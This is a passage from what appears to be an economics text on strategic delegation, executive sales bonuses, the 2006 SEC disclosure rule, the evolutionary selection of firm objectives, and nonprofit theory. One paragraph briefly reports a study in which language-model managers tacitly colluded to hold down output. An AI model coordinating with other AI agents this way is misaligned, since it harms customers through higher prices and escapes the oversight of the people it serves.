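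Each owner chose a weight between 0 and 2 for the firm's own profit, and the rival's profit received one minus that weight. The rival's profit therefore counts in the manager's favor with a weight of 0.4 if the owner chooses 0.6, and counts against the manager by the same amount if the owner chooses 1.4. One group played the price market from the earlier section on restraint. The other played an equivalent market in which managers in effect set quantities. Each owner kept the same manager and weight for three rounds but met a new rival in each. Everyone could see both owners' weights.

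| | Quantities (strategic substitutes) | Prices (strategic complements) |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted weight on own profit** | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| **Average weight chosen** | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| **Owner's profit if managers maximize profit** | 73.5 | 44.4 |
| **Owner's profit predicted with delegation** | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| **Owner's average profit** | 64.5 | 44.6 |

When managers set quantities, owners chose almost exactly the predicted weight and earned less than if they had all left their managers to maximize profit. When managers set prices, owners should have given their managers a share in the rival's profit, but on average they did the reverse. The average weight was above 1 in all five price sessions and showed no sign of falling over time. It was still lower than in the quantity sessions, so the difference was in the predicted direction.

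Potters and Yang attribute the lack of restraint in the contracts to how the managers behaved. Theory predicted that managers in the price market, given their contracts, would charge 6.57 on average, but they charged 7.33. Other price experiments have also found more cooperation than predicted. An owner whose manager already keeps prices high has less reason to pay for more restraint.

The managers also reacted weakly to each other's prices. In theory, a profit-maximizing manager raises the price by 0.4 when the rival's price rises by 1. Potters and Yang's estimates imply that when a contract raised one firm's price by 1, the rival's price rose by only 0.19. Setting *r* to 0.19 in the earlier formula for the price owners want, 8 / (1.2 − 0.8*r*), gives about 7.6. By the same estimates, managers with plain profit contracts would have charged about 7.9. Owners therefore did best by making their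 managers slightly more competitive. Potters and Yang calculate a best weight of 1.10, much closer to the 1.19 that owners chose than to the 0.6 in the theory.

The same calculation makes the success in the quantity market less impressive. In theory, a rival cuts its output by 0.4 units for each extra unit that a contract leads the other firm to make, but the estimates imply a cut of only 0.08, which puts the best weight at about 1.16. An owner facing an average rival would have earned about 68.5 with a weight of 1 and 68.1 with a weight of 1.38, so choosing the predicted contract brought no gain.

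The most common weight in the quantity market was 2, the most competitive one available, and most weights in both markets were above 1. Some participants may have chosen high weights simply because they wanted to beat the other firm or assumed that a competitive manager is a good manager. Either motive would produce aggression whether or not the theory predicts it.

### Delegates and retaliation

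In both experiments, the benefit of a commitment depended on how the other side felt about it, as well as on their best response. A delegate can change those feelings. In Fershtman and Gneezy's 2001 bargaining experiment, responders did worse with an agent whose contract was secret, but proposers earned significantly more when a delegate made the offer for them. Huck and colleagues note that this may be because rejecting a low offer would also have hurt the delegate. The proposer would then have gained from responders' reluctance to hurt an innocent party, not from giving the delegate different aims.

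The Berlin market lacked that protection. Managers there retaliated against other managers, which lowered those managers' pay, even though the owners had chosen the contracts.

*People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back* (2026) reports that people escalated against a rival labeled as human and held back against one labeled as an optimizing machine. If firms respond the same way, an owner who delegates to software could get more of the Stackelberg leader's advantage than the Berlin owners did, because the rival would be more likely to give way.

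*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people handed their decisions to autonomous software agents before a game began. Delegation seems to have worked as a commitment, because it kept participants from changing course in emotional response to others' actions. In one set of these experiments, after seeing large differences in what each person earned, most participants said they would rather have made the decisions themselves.

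### An algorithm that keeps prices high

Researchers have also tested whether people will let software that competes less aggressively set their prices. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam to run firms that sold an identical product and had no production costs. Sixty computerized customers would each pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper firm. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 a round.

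Some participants could use an algorithm that had learned, by playing against other algorithms, to keep the price at 4. If the rival undercut it, it charged 1 in the next round, and it returned to 4 once both firms had charged 1. One group had no algorithm. A second could let the algorithm set their prices, but could not take back control until the next long game began. A third saw the algorithm's prices as recommendations and could choose their own in any round.

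In the first of five games, prices were highest in the group whose delegation was binding. By the last game, prices were significantly higher in the group with no algorithm than in either of the other two groups. Between 45% and 86% of participants used the algorithm, depending on the game and the group, and use fell as they gained experience. Normann and colleagues attribute the fall in prices to participants who overrode the recommendations and those who undercut the algorithm.

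Undercutting the algorithm reduced a firm's own profit in the long run. A firm that charged 3 against the algorithm's 4 would win all the customers and earn 180. If it then charged 1 along with the algorithm, both firms would earn 30 and the algorithm would return to 4. A firm that repeated these two steps would average 105 a round, less than the 120 it could earn by leaving its price at 4, but the firm using the algorithm would average only 15. As with the sales bonus in Berlin, a rival could do a lot of damage while giving up little of its own profit.

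The experiment shows that a binding commitment to restraint can fail even when it includes a punishment for cheating. It did not directly test Miller and Pazgal's model, because owners chose whether to use a fixed pricing strategy rather than how much weight a manager should put on the rival's profit.

Language models may behave differently from people in the same role. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) summarizes a study by Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) that put language models in charge of output in quantity markets. The study found a tendency towards tacit collusion, meaning that the models kept output down without an explicit agreement. Owners of such managers would have less reason to reward restraint, like the owners in Tilburg whose managers were already cooperating. They might have more reason to reward aggression if the other firm's model would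 respond by producing less. A direct test would let competing owners choose their AI managers' objectives and show those objectives to each other.

### The 2006 disclosure rule

The most informative evidence from real companies comes from a change in American disclosure rules. Before 2006, public companies had to report how much they paid their top executives, but few explained in detail how they set that pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission then required them to disclose which performance measures they used and what an executive would receive for reaching a target.

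If a contract influences rivals only when they can see it, the rule requiring firms to publish their executive pay plans should have made sales bonuses more useful to some firms. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, predicted that large firms in industries where firms compete on quantity would start paying executives for revenue once the rule applied. Small firms had less to gain, and firms in industries that compete on price had nothing to gain. The regulator introduced the rule to inform investors, not to influence competition, so its timing is unlikely to reflect conditions in particular product markets.

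The sample has 4,156 yearly observations of 866 companies from 2002 to 2009. For each observation, Bloomfield recorded whether any of the chief executive's pay depended on reaching a sales target. In industries where firms compete on quantity, about 10% of firms added such a target for the first time in the year the rule first applied to them. The figure was more than 15% among firms with above-median market shares and less than 7% among the rest.

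Companies whose financial year ended in December had to comply with the rule for 2006, while most others had another year. Among the larger firms in quantity industries, sales targets became 10 to 13 percentage points more common in 2006 at companies that had to comply than at those that did not yet. The use of sales targets rose by a similar amount in the later group in 2007. In price industries, the 2006 difference was between roughly zero and 4 points and was not statistically significant.

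Bloomfield checked whether the sales targets went with different behavior. A company that adopted one spent about 5% more on production, relative to its assets. Chief executives seem to have cared about the targets too, since it was about ten times as common for a company to just reach its sales target as to just miss it. (Some of them may have done so by bringing forward sales from the following year, which would not require any more production.)

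Rivals' reactions are harder to measure. Bloomfield's estimates imply that when rivals' published use of revenue-based pay rose by one standard deviation, a firm in a quantity industry cut its production costs by about 1% to 1.5%. Bloomfield reports the cut as 2.6%, but that figure is the difference between quantity and price industries. Costs showed no such relationship with sales targets that rivals did not have to publish, as one would expect if firms were responding to the contracts.

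*Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021), the journal version, adds that the change in pay coincided with higher spending on production and lower profit margins. Fershtman and Judd's model predicts both outcomes when several owners pay managers for sales at once. But the 2008 recession came soon after the rule and would have reduced many companies' margins anyway.

### Other reasons to pay for revenue

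Companies have ordinary reasons to reward revenue. Growing sales can be an early sign of future profit, especially at a company spending heavily to win customers. Paying for revenue can also address an agency problem, the difficulty of motivating a manager whose effort the owner can't observe. If costs vary for reasons outside the manager's control, a bonus based on profit exposes the manager to that risk, while a bonus based on revenue does not. In *Compensation Disclosures and Strategic Commitment* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021), Bloomfield himself credits this ordinary theory with a remarkable ability to explain how companies pay people.

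These reasons probably account for most revenue-based pay. The summary statistics in Bloomfield's 2018 study imply that companies had a sales target in about 24% of yearly observations from industries that compete on quantity and about 40% of those from industries that compete on price. If strategic delegation were the main reason for sales targets, they should be more common in the quantity industries. The evidence for strategic delegation therefore comes from which firms changed their contracts when the rule was introduced, not from how common the contracts were.

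Researchers knew less about contracts before 2006, so some sales targets might have existed all along and only become visible with the rule. Bloomfield left out the observations, about 8% of the total, in which a company's description was too vague. Even so, the statistics imply that recorded cash-flow targets rose by about 9 percentage points across the whole sample after the rule, slightly more than the 7-point rise in sales targets. Some of these increases may reflect better reporting or a general fashion for formal targets.

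But neither would readily explain why sales targets rose most at large firms in industries where companies compete on quantity. Bloomfield found no comparable pattern for targets based on earnings or cash flow. Nor did those firms change how much of the chief executive's pay was at risk, which they might have done if more volatile costs had worsened the agency problem. It is possible but unlikely that, for reasons unrelated to strategy, these firms became more interested in revenue in the same year that they had to publish their contracts, and that companies with later deadlines did so a year afterwards.

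The classification of industries is a bigger weakness. Bloomfield's main method comes from Kedia (2006), who used companies' quarterly accounts to estimate whether a firm gains less from expanding its sales when its rivals' sales are higher. If it does, the firms' sales are strategic substitutes. Bloomfield also used two rougher methods, one based on an industry's investment in plant and equipment and the other on its spending on research and advertising. The three methods agree on only 21 of the 48 industries. Steel, for example, is a price industry by Kedia's method and a quantity industry by the other two.

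Random mistakes would make the contrast between the two groups harder to find, so it is encouraging that all three methods show it. Mistakes that are not random could still mislead, because an industry with a lot of plant and little advertising differs from others in many ways, some of which may affect how boards use sales targets.

Kedia's own findings about pay are less persuasive than the method. According to Potters and Yang's summary, executives' pay in industries with strategic substitutes was related less closely to profits and more closely to sales. That fits the theory, but the evidence comes from comparing different industries, not from a change in the rules. It also seems at odds with Bloomfield's finding that explicit sales targets were less common in quantity industries. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Kedia studied how pay moved with sales, while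 Bloomfield recorded what companies said they were paying for.

### Whether pay plans change prices

Critics have also doubted that annual bonuses matter much to chief executives who own a lot of their companies' stock. Bloomfield (2023), in *Performance Pay Plans, Power and Product Prices*, looked for effects on the prices of about 300,000 products sold in American shops and made by more than 100 packaged-goods companies, such as Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble.

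Bloomfield compared products sold by the same company, since the chief executive's pay plan is the same for all of them but the company may dominate the market for one and be a minor seller of another. When the chief executive's pay depended on sales, prices were lower for products where the company had a large market share, but not for those where its share was negligible. Pay based on final earnings, which holds the executive responsible for every cost, had the opposite relationship with prices.

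The price cuts came slowly after a company adopted sales-based pay, and Bloomfield could not detect them in the months around the change. Managers may first invest in capacity. Alternatively, companies may adopt sales-based pay alongside a longer-term plan to expand, in which case the board would have cut prices anyway. Comparing products within a company rules out many other explanations, but not those that apply only to the markets where the company is strong.

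There is reasonable support overall for the prediction that sales incentives make firms compete more aggressively. Revenue-based pay is associated with higher production and lower prices, and large firms in industries that compete on quantity adopted more of it when rivals could see it. There is much less evidence that a firm profits from its own sales bonus. Laboratory owners who offered one lost money or gained nothing, because their rivals barely cut output. Outside the laboratory, rivals' measured response was also small, and margins fell.

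### The search for paid restraint

The best-known field evidence for restraint comes from Aggarwal and Samwick, in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*. They found that in more competitive industries, executives' pay depended less strongly on performance, and argued that shareholders were trying to soften competition. As Bloomfield describes their published results, executives' bonuses in those industries also moved more closely with rivals' performance. Owners who wanted managers to keep prices high would produce this pattern by rewarding them when rivals did well.

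Several other things would also make executive pay rise with rivals' performance. When demand rises across an industry, all its firms do well, so a board that rewards its chief executive for a good year will also appear to be rewarding rivals' success. The study compares industries with each other and has nothing like the 2006 rule to separate what boards intended from the effects of industry conditions.

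In published contracts, companies that tie executive pay to other firms' performance generally reward the executive for outperforming those firms. The share of firms with such plans grew from about 11% in 2006 to about 29% in 2019, according to Bloomfield, who found that large sellers cut their prices soon after adopting plans based on accounting profits. Some of these companies sell food and household goods, which Kedia's method classifies as industries where firms compete on price. In theory, owners in those industries should instead reward executives when rivals do well.

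Boards usually compare a company with its peers to remove the luck that affects all of them and better judge what the chief executive contributed. Any effect on competition may be accidental. SF Magazine's *The effect of relative performance evaluations* describes a study in which companies whose peer groups overlapped most took about 36% more competitive actions a year than companies with no overlap, and had lower operating margins.

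The overall effect on markets seems to be small. *Crushing the Competition* (Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen, 2025) examined more than 350,000 executive pay contracts from 2006 to 2021. About 90% of the performance goals were absolute, and many of the relative ones compared the company with a broad stock-market index such as the S&P 500, which an executive can hardly hope to beat by undercutting a competitor. Among firms using relative goals in 2021, about 40% relied entirely on an index.

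Bongioanni and colleagues then put these contracts into a model of quantity competition between American companies. In the simulation, relative goals made customers about 0.1% better off and lowered profits by about 0.1%. This result assumes that executives pursue the goals in their contracts.

The evidence for restraint is therefore weak. In Tilburg, owners who in theory would have gained from restraint made their managers more competitive, and in Düsseldorf and Potsdam the option of delegating to a restrained algorithm led to lower prices. Conditions that affect a whole industry can explain the field evidence that is consistent with restraint.

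Companies may still pay managers for restraint. Potters and Yang note that Bloomfield had no reliable data to test for this in industries where companies compete on price. A board can encourage restraint without mentioning rivals, for example by choosing a cautious chief executive or leaving sales out of the bonus plan. A published promise to reward a manager for a competitor's profits would draw antitrust scrutiny, so the companies with the most to gain from such an arrangement also have the most reason not to write it down.

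## Whether competition still selects profit maximizers

The theory assumes that owners work out which contract will earn them the most. Real owners may not manage that, but it might not matter. If firms with profitable contracts grow and others shrink, those contracts will spread even if nobody knows why they work. Economists have long used an argument of this kind to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. It has four steps:

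1. Firms make decisions in different ways.
2. A firm's way of making decisions lasts for some time, and other firms can copy it.
3. Firms that earn more are more likely to survive, grow and attract imitators.
4. The firms that earn the most are those that aim at profit, or at least behave as if they did.

If all four steps are true, most firms will eventually behave like profit maximizers, whatever their managers think they are doing. Strategic delegation is compatible with the first three but contradicts the fourth.

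Alchian argued that a firm survives if it makes a positive profit, which need not be the largest possible, and that it only has to do better than its actual competitors. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on random roads, only one of which has gas stations. Soon everyone still moving is on that road, although nobody chose it for the gas. Alchian did not take the fourth step, but Milton Friedman did three years later.

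In the example of the Chicago roads, drivers who have gas keep going whether or not they sought it. Competition can likewise select for high profit without selecting for the aim of making a profit. In the quantity market where each unit costs 40 to make, a firm that pays its manager a bonus of 12 a unit produces more than would maximize its profit given its rival's output, so it isn't even behaving as if it maximized profit. Yet it earns 448 against a profit-seeking rival, compared with 400 without the bonus.

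### Selection across many markets

Suppose there are thousands of separate two-firm markets like this one. Some firms are sales-seekers, whose managers get the bonus of 12, and the rest are profit-seekers. Every year the firms pair up at random, see each other's contracts and compete. Each type then multiplies in proportion to its average profit.

The earlier table of profits implies that sales-seekers earn more on average than profit maximizers whatever the mix of firms, by 48 when sales-seekers are rare and by 32 when they are nearly universal. If they start as 1% of all firms, they will be 99% after about 80 years. Average profit falls from 400 to about 288 over that time, so selection for high profit leaves every firm earning less.

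Restraint also spreads when firms compete on price. A restrained firm here puts a weight of 0.4 on its rival's profit. In the price market that Potters and Yang used, its advantage is only 1.2 when such firms are rare, so restraint spreads slowly at first. The advantage rises to 8.9 when nearly all firms are restrained, and their share takes about 150 years to grow from 1% to 99%. This time the firms end up with higher profits, and their customers pay higher prices.

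If firms only have to avoid losses, as in Alchian's account, the result depends on their fixed costs. In the quantity market, when each firm has a fixed cost of 270 a year, only a profit-seeker facing a sales-seeker loses money, because it earns 256 before fixed costs. When the fixed cost is 300, two sales-seekers facing each other also lose money, since each earns only 288. Either type of firm then fails whenever its rival is a sales-seeker, so selection favors neither.

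### Beating the firm next door

Now suppose a firm survives by earning more than the rival in its own market. This could happen if demand is shrinking and the market will soon have room for only one of them. Sales-seekers still earn more than their rivals, 448 to 256, but restrained firms now earn less than theirs, 45.6 to 58.3, even though restraint has raised their profit.

A firm can also win this kind of contest by lowering its own profit, if doing so lowers its competitors' profits more. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that when firms have market power, a firm may outlast profit-maximizing competitors this way, and called the behavior spiteful. The secret sales bonus from the earlier section is an example, since it lowers the firm's own profit from 400 to 364 but its unsuspecting rival's from 400 to 280.

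Unlike strategic delegation, spite therefore works even if rivals never see the contract or react to it. It can also take firms much further from profit maximization. In the quantity market, both firms earn the same margin on each unit, so the larger firm earns more whenever the price is above cost. If survival depends on earning more than the rival, bonuses will keep rising until they reach 30 a unit. Each firm then produces 30 units, the price is 40 and neither makes a profit, but a firm that cut back would fall behind. In the price market, the same process would lower prices from the ordinary 6.67 to 4 and each firm's profit from 44.4 to 28.8.

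Copying can have the same effect without any firm going out of business. Alchian thought that uncertain managers would imitate whatever successful firms had in common. Suppose both firms make 20 units and earn 400 each, until one raises its output to 26. It earns 364 and the other earns 280, so the other copies it, and each then earns 208. If one then raises its output to 30, it earns 120 and the other earns 104. The other copies it again, and neither makes any profit. At each step, the firm that expanded looks successful because it earns more than the other, even though both firms' profits have fallen.

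Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that imitation leads identical firms that compete by choosing quantities to this outcome, which economists call Walrasian. In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) found that the result no longer holds if the firms' costs differ even slightly. In theory, the firms would then spend some of the time at every outcome in which they all choose the same output. But in laboratory markets, the Walrasian outcome still predicted people's behavior well.

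Which kind of selection matters more depends on where firms get their money and whom they copy. An investor who can choose among hundreds of industries will compare a firm's profit with profits in other industries, and restraint can survive that comparison. Restraint is less likely to survive if managers copy the leader in their own industry or if boards reward them for outperforming close competitors.

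### How aims evolve

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a general method for studying such questions, the indirect evolutionary approach. Each player acts on an aim that may differ from its material payoff, such as money, but material payoffs determine which aims become more common. Selection takes the place of the owner who chooses a manager's contract.

Helmut Bester and Güth used the indirect evolutionary approach to ask whether altruism could survive. Alex Possajennikov studied the same kind of model, in which each player puts a positive or negative weight on the other's payoff, as a manager does under a relative-profit contract. If firms in the Potters and Yang market can see each other's aims, the stable weight is the one that profit-seeking owners would write into their managers' contracts. It is positive when the firms set prices and negative when they set quantities.

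Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that in almost every game, and for almost every way a player's aim could depart from its material payoff, some amount of departure benefits the player. So any process in which higher-earning aims spread will not produce a population of pure payoff maximizers.

The proof compares the direct cost of pursuing an objective other than profit with its strategic effect. Suppose one firm in the quantity market offers its manager a bonus of 1 per unit. This directly costs the firm 0.4 in profit, but the rival's response adds 6.9. With a bonus of 0.1, the direct cost is only 0.004 and the response adds 0.67. Cutting the bonus tenfold makes the gain about ten times smaller but the cost a hundred times smaller, because a firm that is already maximizing profit loses almost nothing from a tiny change in output. A small enough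 distortion in the right direction therefore raises profit whenever the rival responds at all.

The theorem has exceptions, including the earlier market in which buyers always spend 100 in total, because there a small change in one firm's output hardly affects the other's best choice. The theorem also assumes that choices can vary by degrees. In the entry example at the start, firm B could only fight or accommodate, and a weight on market share of less than 0.1 changed nothing. The theorem does not establish which direction the distortion will take or how large the gain will be, and the gain could be as small as a millionth.

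One of Heifetz and colleagues' examples has exact numbers. Two players overestimate or underestimate what they earn from each unit they produce, which affects their choices in the same way as a sales bonus or penalty. If *a* is the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the cost, and *b* measures how closely the products compete, the population converges on an overestimate of

*b*²*a* / (4 + 2*b* − *b*²).

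In the running example *a* is 60, and as the products become identical, *b* approaches 1 and the overestimate approaches 12. This equals the bonus that Fershtman and Judd's owners would choose, but here it arises among overconfident sellers who have no owners or contracts. The overestimate is 3.2 if *b* is 0.5 and zero if the products don't compete. The companion article *The dynamic evolution of preferences* looks for general conditions that determine which preferences remain in the long run.

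In *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation*, Dufwenberg and Güth (1997) compared selection and delegation in a single market. They found that selection produced sellers who cared about sales as well as profit, while delegation left output at the level profit-seekers would have set.

The difference comes from the contract Dufwenberg and Güth studied. Each agent paid the costs of production and earned a fixed commission on every unit, so an agent's best output did not depend on what the rival produced. An owner can't gain from commitment when the rival doesn't react, as in the earlier example where both owners ordered fixed outputs. They argue that the result would hold if agents also received a share of revenue. That seems too strong, because an agent with such a share cuts output when the rival expands, so the rival's owner can profit by committing to sell more.

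### When nobody can see the aim

The main objection to these results is that aims are usually hidden, a case Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied in 2007. According to Ao and Wu's *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), the common finding in this literature is that selection weakly favors players who maximize their material payoff when players meet at random and can't see each other's preferences. Their paper applies the approach to people who choose constrained AI agents.

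Profit-seekers have the advantage whichever type is common, for the same reason as with secret contracts. A firm earns less by secretly paying a bonus than by paying none.

The table combines the two questions. For each contract, it lists the profit of the first firm to try that contract when all the others seek profit, followed by the profit that firm has to beat.

| | Success means high profit across many markets | Success means beating the rival in the same market |
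|---|---|---|
| **Visible sales bonus** | Spreads (448, 400) | Spreads (448, 256) |
| **Hidden sales bonus** | Dies out (364, 400) | Spreads (364, 280) |
| **Visible restraint** | Spreads (45.6, 44.4) | Dies out (45.6, 58.3) |
| **Hidden restraint** | Dies out (41.3, 44.4) | Dies out (41.3, 53.9) |

Restraint therefore needs more favorable conditions than aggression. It spreads only if rivals can see it and the firm doesn't have to beat them.

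Firms often have partial information about each other, and that may be enough to stop competition from selecting profit maximizers. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, the population still doesn't converge to payoff maximizers when players observe each other's aims with random errors of limited size. They report similar results when the aims are completely hidden in some fraction of encounters.

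Mimicry is harder to deal with. A firm that only pretends to have a bonus of 12 can earn 484, compared with 448 for a firm that really has one, because its rival cuts output but it doesn't have to overproduce. If rivals judge by signs that any firm can imitate, such as a boastful chief executive, imitators will multiply until the signs mean nothing. Ao and Wu describe a 2011 argument by Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson that the result may be an endless cycle of new signals and new mimics. A published contract is harder to fake, unless the owner and manager can rewrite it in private.

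### Owners, crowded markets and takeovers

Owners in Fershtman and Judd's model offer sales bonuses to make more money, and selection across markets does favor owners who choose their contracts well. The assumption of profit maximization can therefore be defended for owners. But economists use it to predict prices and output, which depend on what managers do. The price is 60 when managers maximize profit and 52 when they receive the bonuses.

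The two assumptions also lead to different predictions about how the price responds to a change in costs. If a tax adds 10 to the cost of each unit, the price rises by 6.67 when managers maximize profit. When managers receive sales bonuses, it rises by 8 once the owners have adjusted the bonuses. Alchian's claim that economists can predict the direction of such changes still holds, but an economist who assumed profit maximization would underestimate the price increase.

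Selection may not even favor owners who want profit. An owner who cares only about money has a reason to secretly renegotiate the manager's bonus once the rival has cut back. A founder who wants to run the biggest firm in the industry has no such reason, so rivals can take that ambition more seriously than a contract. If the ambition makes the firm expand about as much as the most profitable bonus would, the founder may earn more than a profit-seeking owner whose commitments rivals don't believe.

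Another defense is that profit maximizers win when there are many firms, since no single firm can then influence the others much. This holds if costs rise steeply as firms expand, which keeps each firm small. It fails in the running example, where a firm can make any number of units at 40 each. Ten profit-seeking firms would each earn 29.8. If one of them publicly offers its manager a bonus of 27 a unit, that firm makes 30 units, the other nine cut back to 3 units each, and it earns 90 while each of them earns 9. Relative to its rivals, a lone sales-seeker can therefore do better in a crowded market than in a market of two.

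Some standard predictions still hold approximately when a market has many firms. With ten firms, the price is 45.5 if none offers a bonus and 40.6 if all offer the equilibrium bonus. Both prices are close to the cost of 40, so economists who wrongly assume that managers maximize profit will be roughly right about the price.

Selection can also favor profit-maximizing firms. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) found that it did so in a model of a whole economy, but that long-run behavior still did not match models that assume all firms maximize profit. One complication, noted in the working-paper version, is that prices change as some firms grow and others shrink, so a firm that succeeds at today's prices won't necessarily succeed at the prices its own growth helps create.

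Takeovers are a more direct threat to managers who don't pursue profit. If a manager wastes money, an outsider can buy the firm cheaply, replace the manager and keep the gain. This works against a monopolist that pays its manager for sales, and against a firm whose bonus is too high. For example, a firm that pays its manager for revenue alone earns a profit of 311 against a profit-seeking rival, and a buyer who switched to the best bonus, 15 a unit, would raise that profit to 450.

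But a buyer would lose money by removing a bonus that was already raising the firm's profit. If both firms paid a bonus of 12 a unit and a new owner openly abolished it at one, that firm's profit would fall from 288 to 256. Likewise, if a buyer turned one of two restrained firms into a profit-seeker, that firm's profit would fall from 67.2 to 58.3. Takeovers therefore push firms towards the contracts that Fershtman and Judd's owners would choose, not towards managers who maximize profit.

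A takeover can still destroy the commitment if it comes after the rival has bound itself to a lower output. The buyer then gains by dropping the bonus, just as an owner and manager would gain by secretly rewriting the contract. A rival that expects this won't cut its output. An active takeover market can therefore make the bonus less credible, even though no buyer would gain from abolishing it before the rival commits.

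### A moral rule as a commitment

Firms in these examples commit themselves by changing what their managers want. In *Moral Geometry*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) found another way to commit, using a player that reasons by a rule inspired by Immanuel Kant. A Kantian player considers whether it would gain if everyone changed their actions by the same percentage, rather than if it changed its own action alone.

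When firms compete on quantity, a firm that follows this rule loses the whole market to an ordinary profit-seeker. In the running example, a Kantian firm is satisfied only when the two firms together make 30 units, the output of a monopolist. The profit-seeker's best response takes the total above 30 unless the Kantian firm makes nothing. The Kantian firm therefore keeps cutting back until it has left the market, and its rival makes 30 units and earns the monopoly profit of 900.

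The rule does less damage when firms compete on price. In Sloev and Lianos' example, each firm's sales equal 10 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and production costs nothing. Two profit-seekers would each charge 6.67 and earn 44.4. A Kantian firm charges 8.57 and earns 42.9, while its profit-seeking rival charges 7.14 and earns 51.0. The Kantian firm raises its price too far because it reasons as if the rival would match any increase percentage for percentage, when the rival adds only 25 cents for every dollar.

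Sloev and Lianos then let the Kantian player choose the scale on which it measures actions, publicly and irreversibly, before the game begins. The scale doesn't change the available prices or the profits they yield, but an equal percentage change on the new scale can mean a large change in one firm's price and a small change in the other's. With the right scale, the Kantian firm reasons as if its rival will add 25 cents for every dollar it adds to its own price, which is what the rival does. It charges 7.14 and earns 44.6, the same as a Stackelberg leader.

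This doesn't work when firms compete on quantity, because the rival moves in the opposite direction from the Kantian firm. Any scale that treats both players alike, and on which a larger number always means a larger action, makes the Kantian firm reason as if both will move in the same direction. The right scale can keep the Kantian firm from being driven out and bring its profit arbitrarily close to 400, but never above it.

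The result extends the theory of strategic delegation to a player whose material payoffs and stated principle both stay fixed. As before, the player gains from restraint only if its rival responds with restraint too. The gain is only 0.2 on a profit of 44.4. Sloev and Lianos verified only that the Kantian player would reject small proportional changes from this outcome, so it might still prefer a large change.

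The paper does not study selection, but its profit figures suggest what selection would do. The simple Kantian firm earns less than profit-seekers elsewhere and less than its own rival, so it would die out whether selection depended on average profit or on profit relative to the rival. The firm with the right scale earns 44.6, compared with 44.4 for profit-seekers elsewhere, so it would slowly spread if selection depended on average profit. It would lose if selection depended on relative profit, because its rival raises its own price by part of the same amount and earns 46.0.

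## Commitments aimed at customers and donors

Sales bonuses and promises of restraint benefit a firm only if they change the behavior of a rival or potential rival. A firm can also gain from a commitment that reassures its customers or donors, even if no rival reacts.

A family choosing a nursing home can't monitor how the staff will treat a confused relative or specify it in a contract. Sedatives keep residents quiet more cheaply than attention does, and Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, cite evidence from the economist Burton Weisbrod that for-profit homes used more sedatives than nonprofit homes. A home that gave up its financial interest in such savings might be able to charge more.

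### Contract failure

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out the standard theory of nonprofits in his 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. He used the term contract failure for cases where buyers know too little about what they are getting to hold the seller to a contract. A for-profit seller can then promise good quality, deliver poor quality and keep the savings.

The law forbids a nonprofit to distribute its surplus to the people who control it, a rule lawyers call the nondistribution constraint. Because of this rule, a nonprofit's managers have less to gain from cheating, and buyers who know this may prefer nonprofits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) gives the example of students who choose a nonprofit college because they expect it to put education ahead of profit.

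Donors are more exposed than customers because they often pay for something that other people receive, and they can't get their money back. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure helps explain only nonprofits that depend on donors, and that those serving their own customers solve a different problem. Glaeser and Shleifer apply the idea of contract failure to both kinds of nonprofit.

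### Why a selfish founder might choose nonprofit status

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder first chooses between for-profit and nonprofit status. Customers then pay before the founder chooses the quality, which no court can verify. Delivering poor quality hurts the founder's reputation or conscience. The founder of a nonprofit can't take the surplus as cash but can spend it on perks, such as a better office or longer vacations. The founder values a dollar of perks less than a dollar of cash.

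Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10 and customers pay $20 for each point they expect. Providing quality *q* costs *q*² dollars. Each point below 10 hurts the founder, through reputation or conscience, as much as losing $4 would, and the founder values a dollar of perks at 50 cents.

At quality *q*, raising quality slightly costs the founder money at a rate of 2*q* per point and spares the founder a loss worth 4 per point. A for-profit founder therefore raises quality to 2, where the two rates are equal. A nonprofit founder values the money half as much, so she counts the cost as *q* per point and raises quality to 4. Customers foresee both choices.

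| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality** | 2 | 4 |
| **Price** | 40 | 80 |
| **Cost of production** | 4 | 16 |
| **Surplus** | 36 | 64 |
| **Value of the surplus to the founder** | 36 | 32 |
| **Personal cost of poor quality** | 32 | 24 |
| **Founder's net gain** | 4 | 8 |

The founder does better with the nonprofit, despite losing half the value of its surplus. A for-profit founder couldn't get the same price by promising a quality of 4. Once customers had paid, the founder could cut quality to 2, save 12 in cash and lose 8 in reputation or conscience. The same cut would give a nonprofit founder only 6 in perks.

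In general, a selfish founder prefers nonprofit status when

(*b* + *m*)(*q*ₙ − *q*ᶠ) − [*c*(*q*ₙ) − *c*(*q*ᶠ)] > (1 − *d*) × the nonprofit's surplus.

Here *b* is the founder's personal cost per point of missing quality, *m* is what customers pay per point, *c* is the cost of production, and *d* is the value of a dollar of perks. The nonprofit's quality is *q*ₙ and the for-profit firm's is *q*ᶠ. The left side is what for-profit founders would gain if they could commit to the nonprofit's quality, and this gain is 36 in the example. The right side is the loss from taking the surplus as perks, which is 32.

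The founder will choose nonprofit status only if customers value the extra quality enough. If they still paid the for-profit firm 40 but paid the nonprofit less than 72, the founder would choose for-profit status. Nonprofit status is also less attractive in a lucrative business. If customers would pay 20 more regardless of quality, the for-profit founder would gain all 20 and the nonprofit founder only 10, so for-profit status would be better, by 24 to 18. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit.

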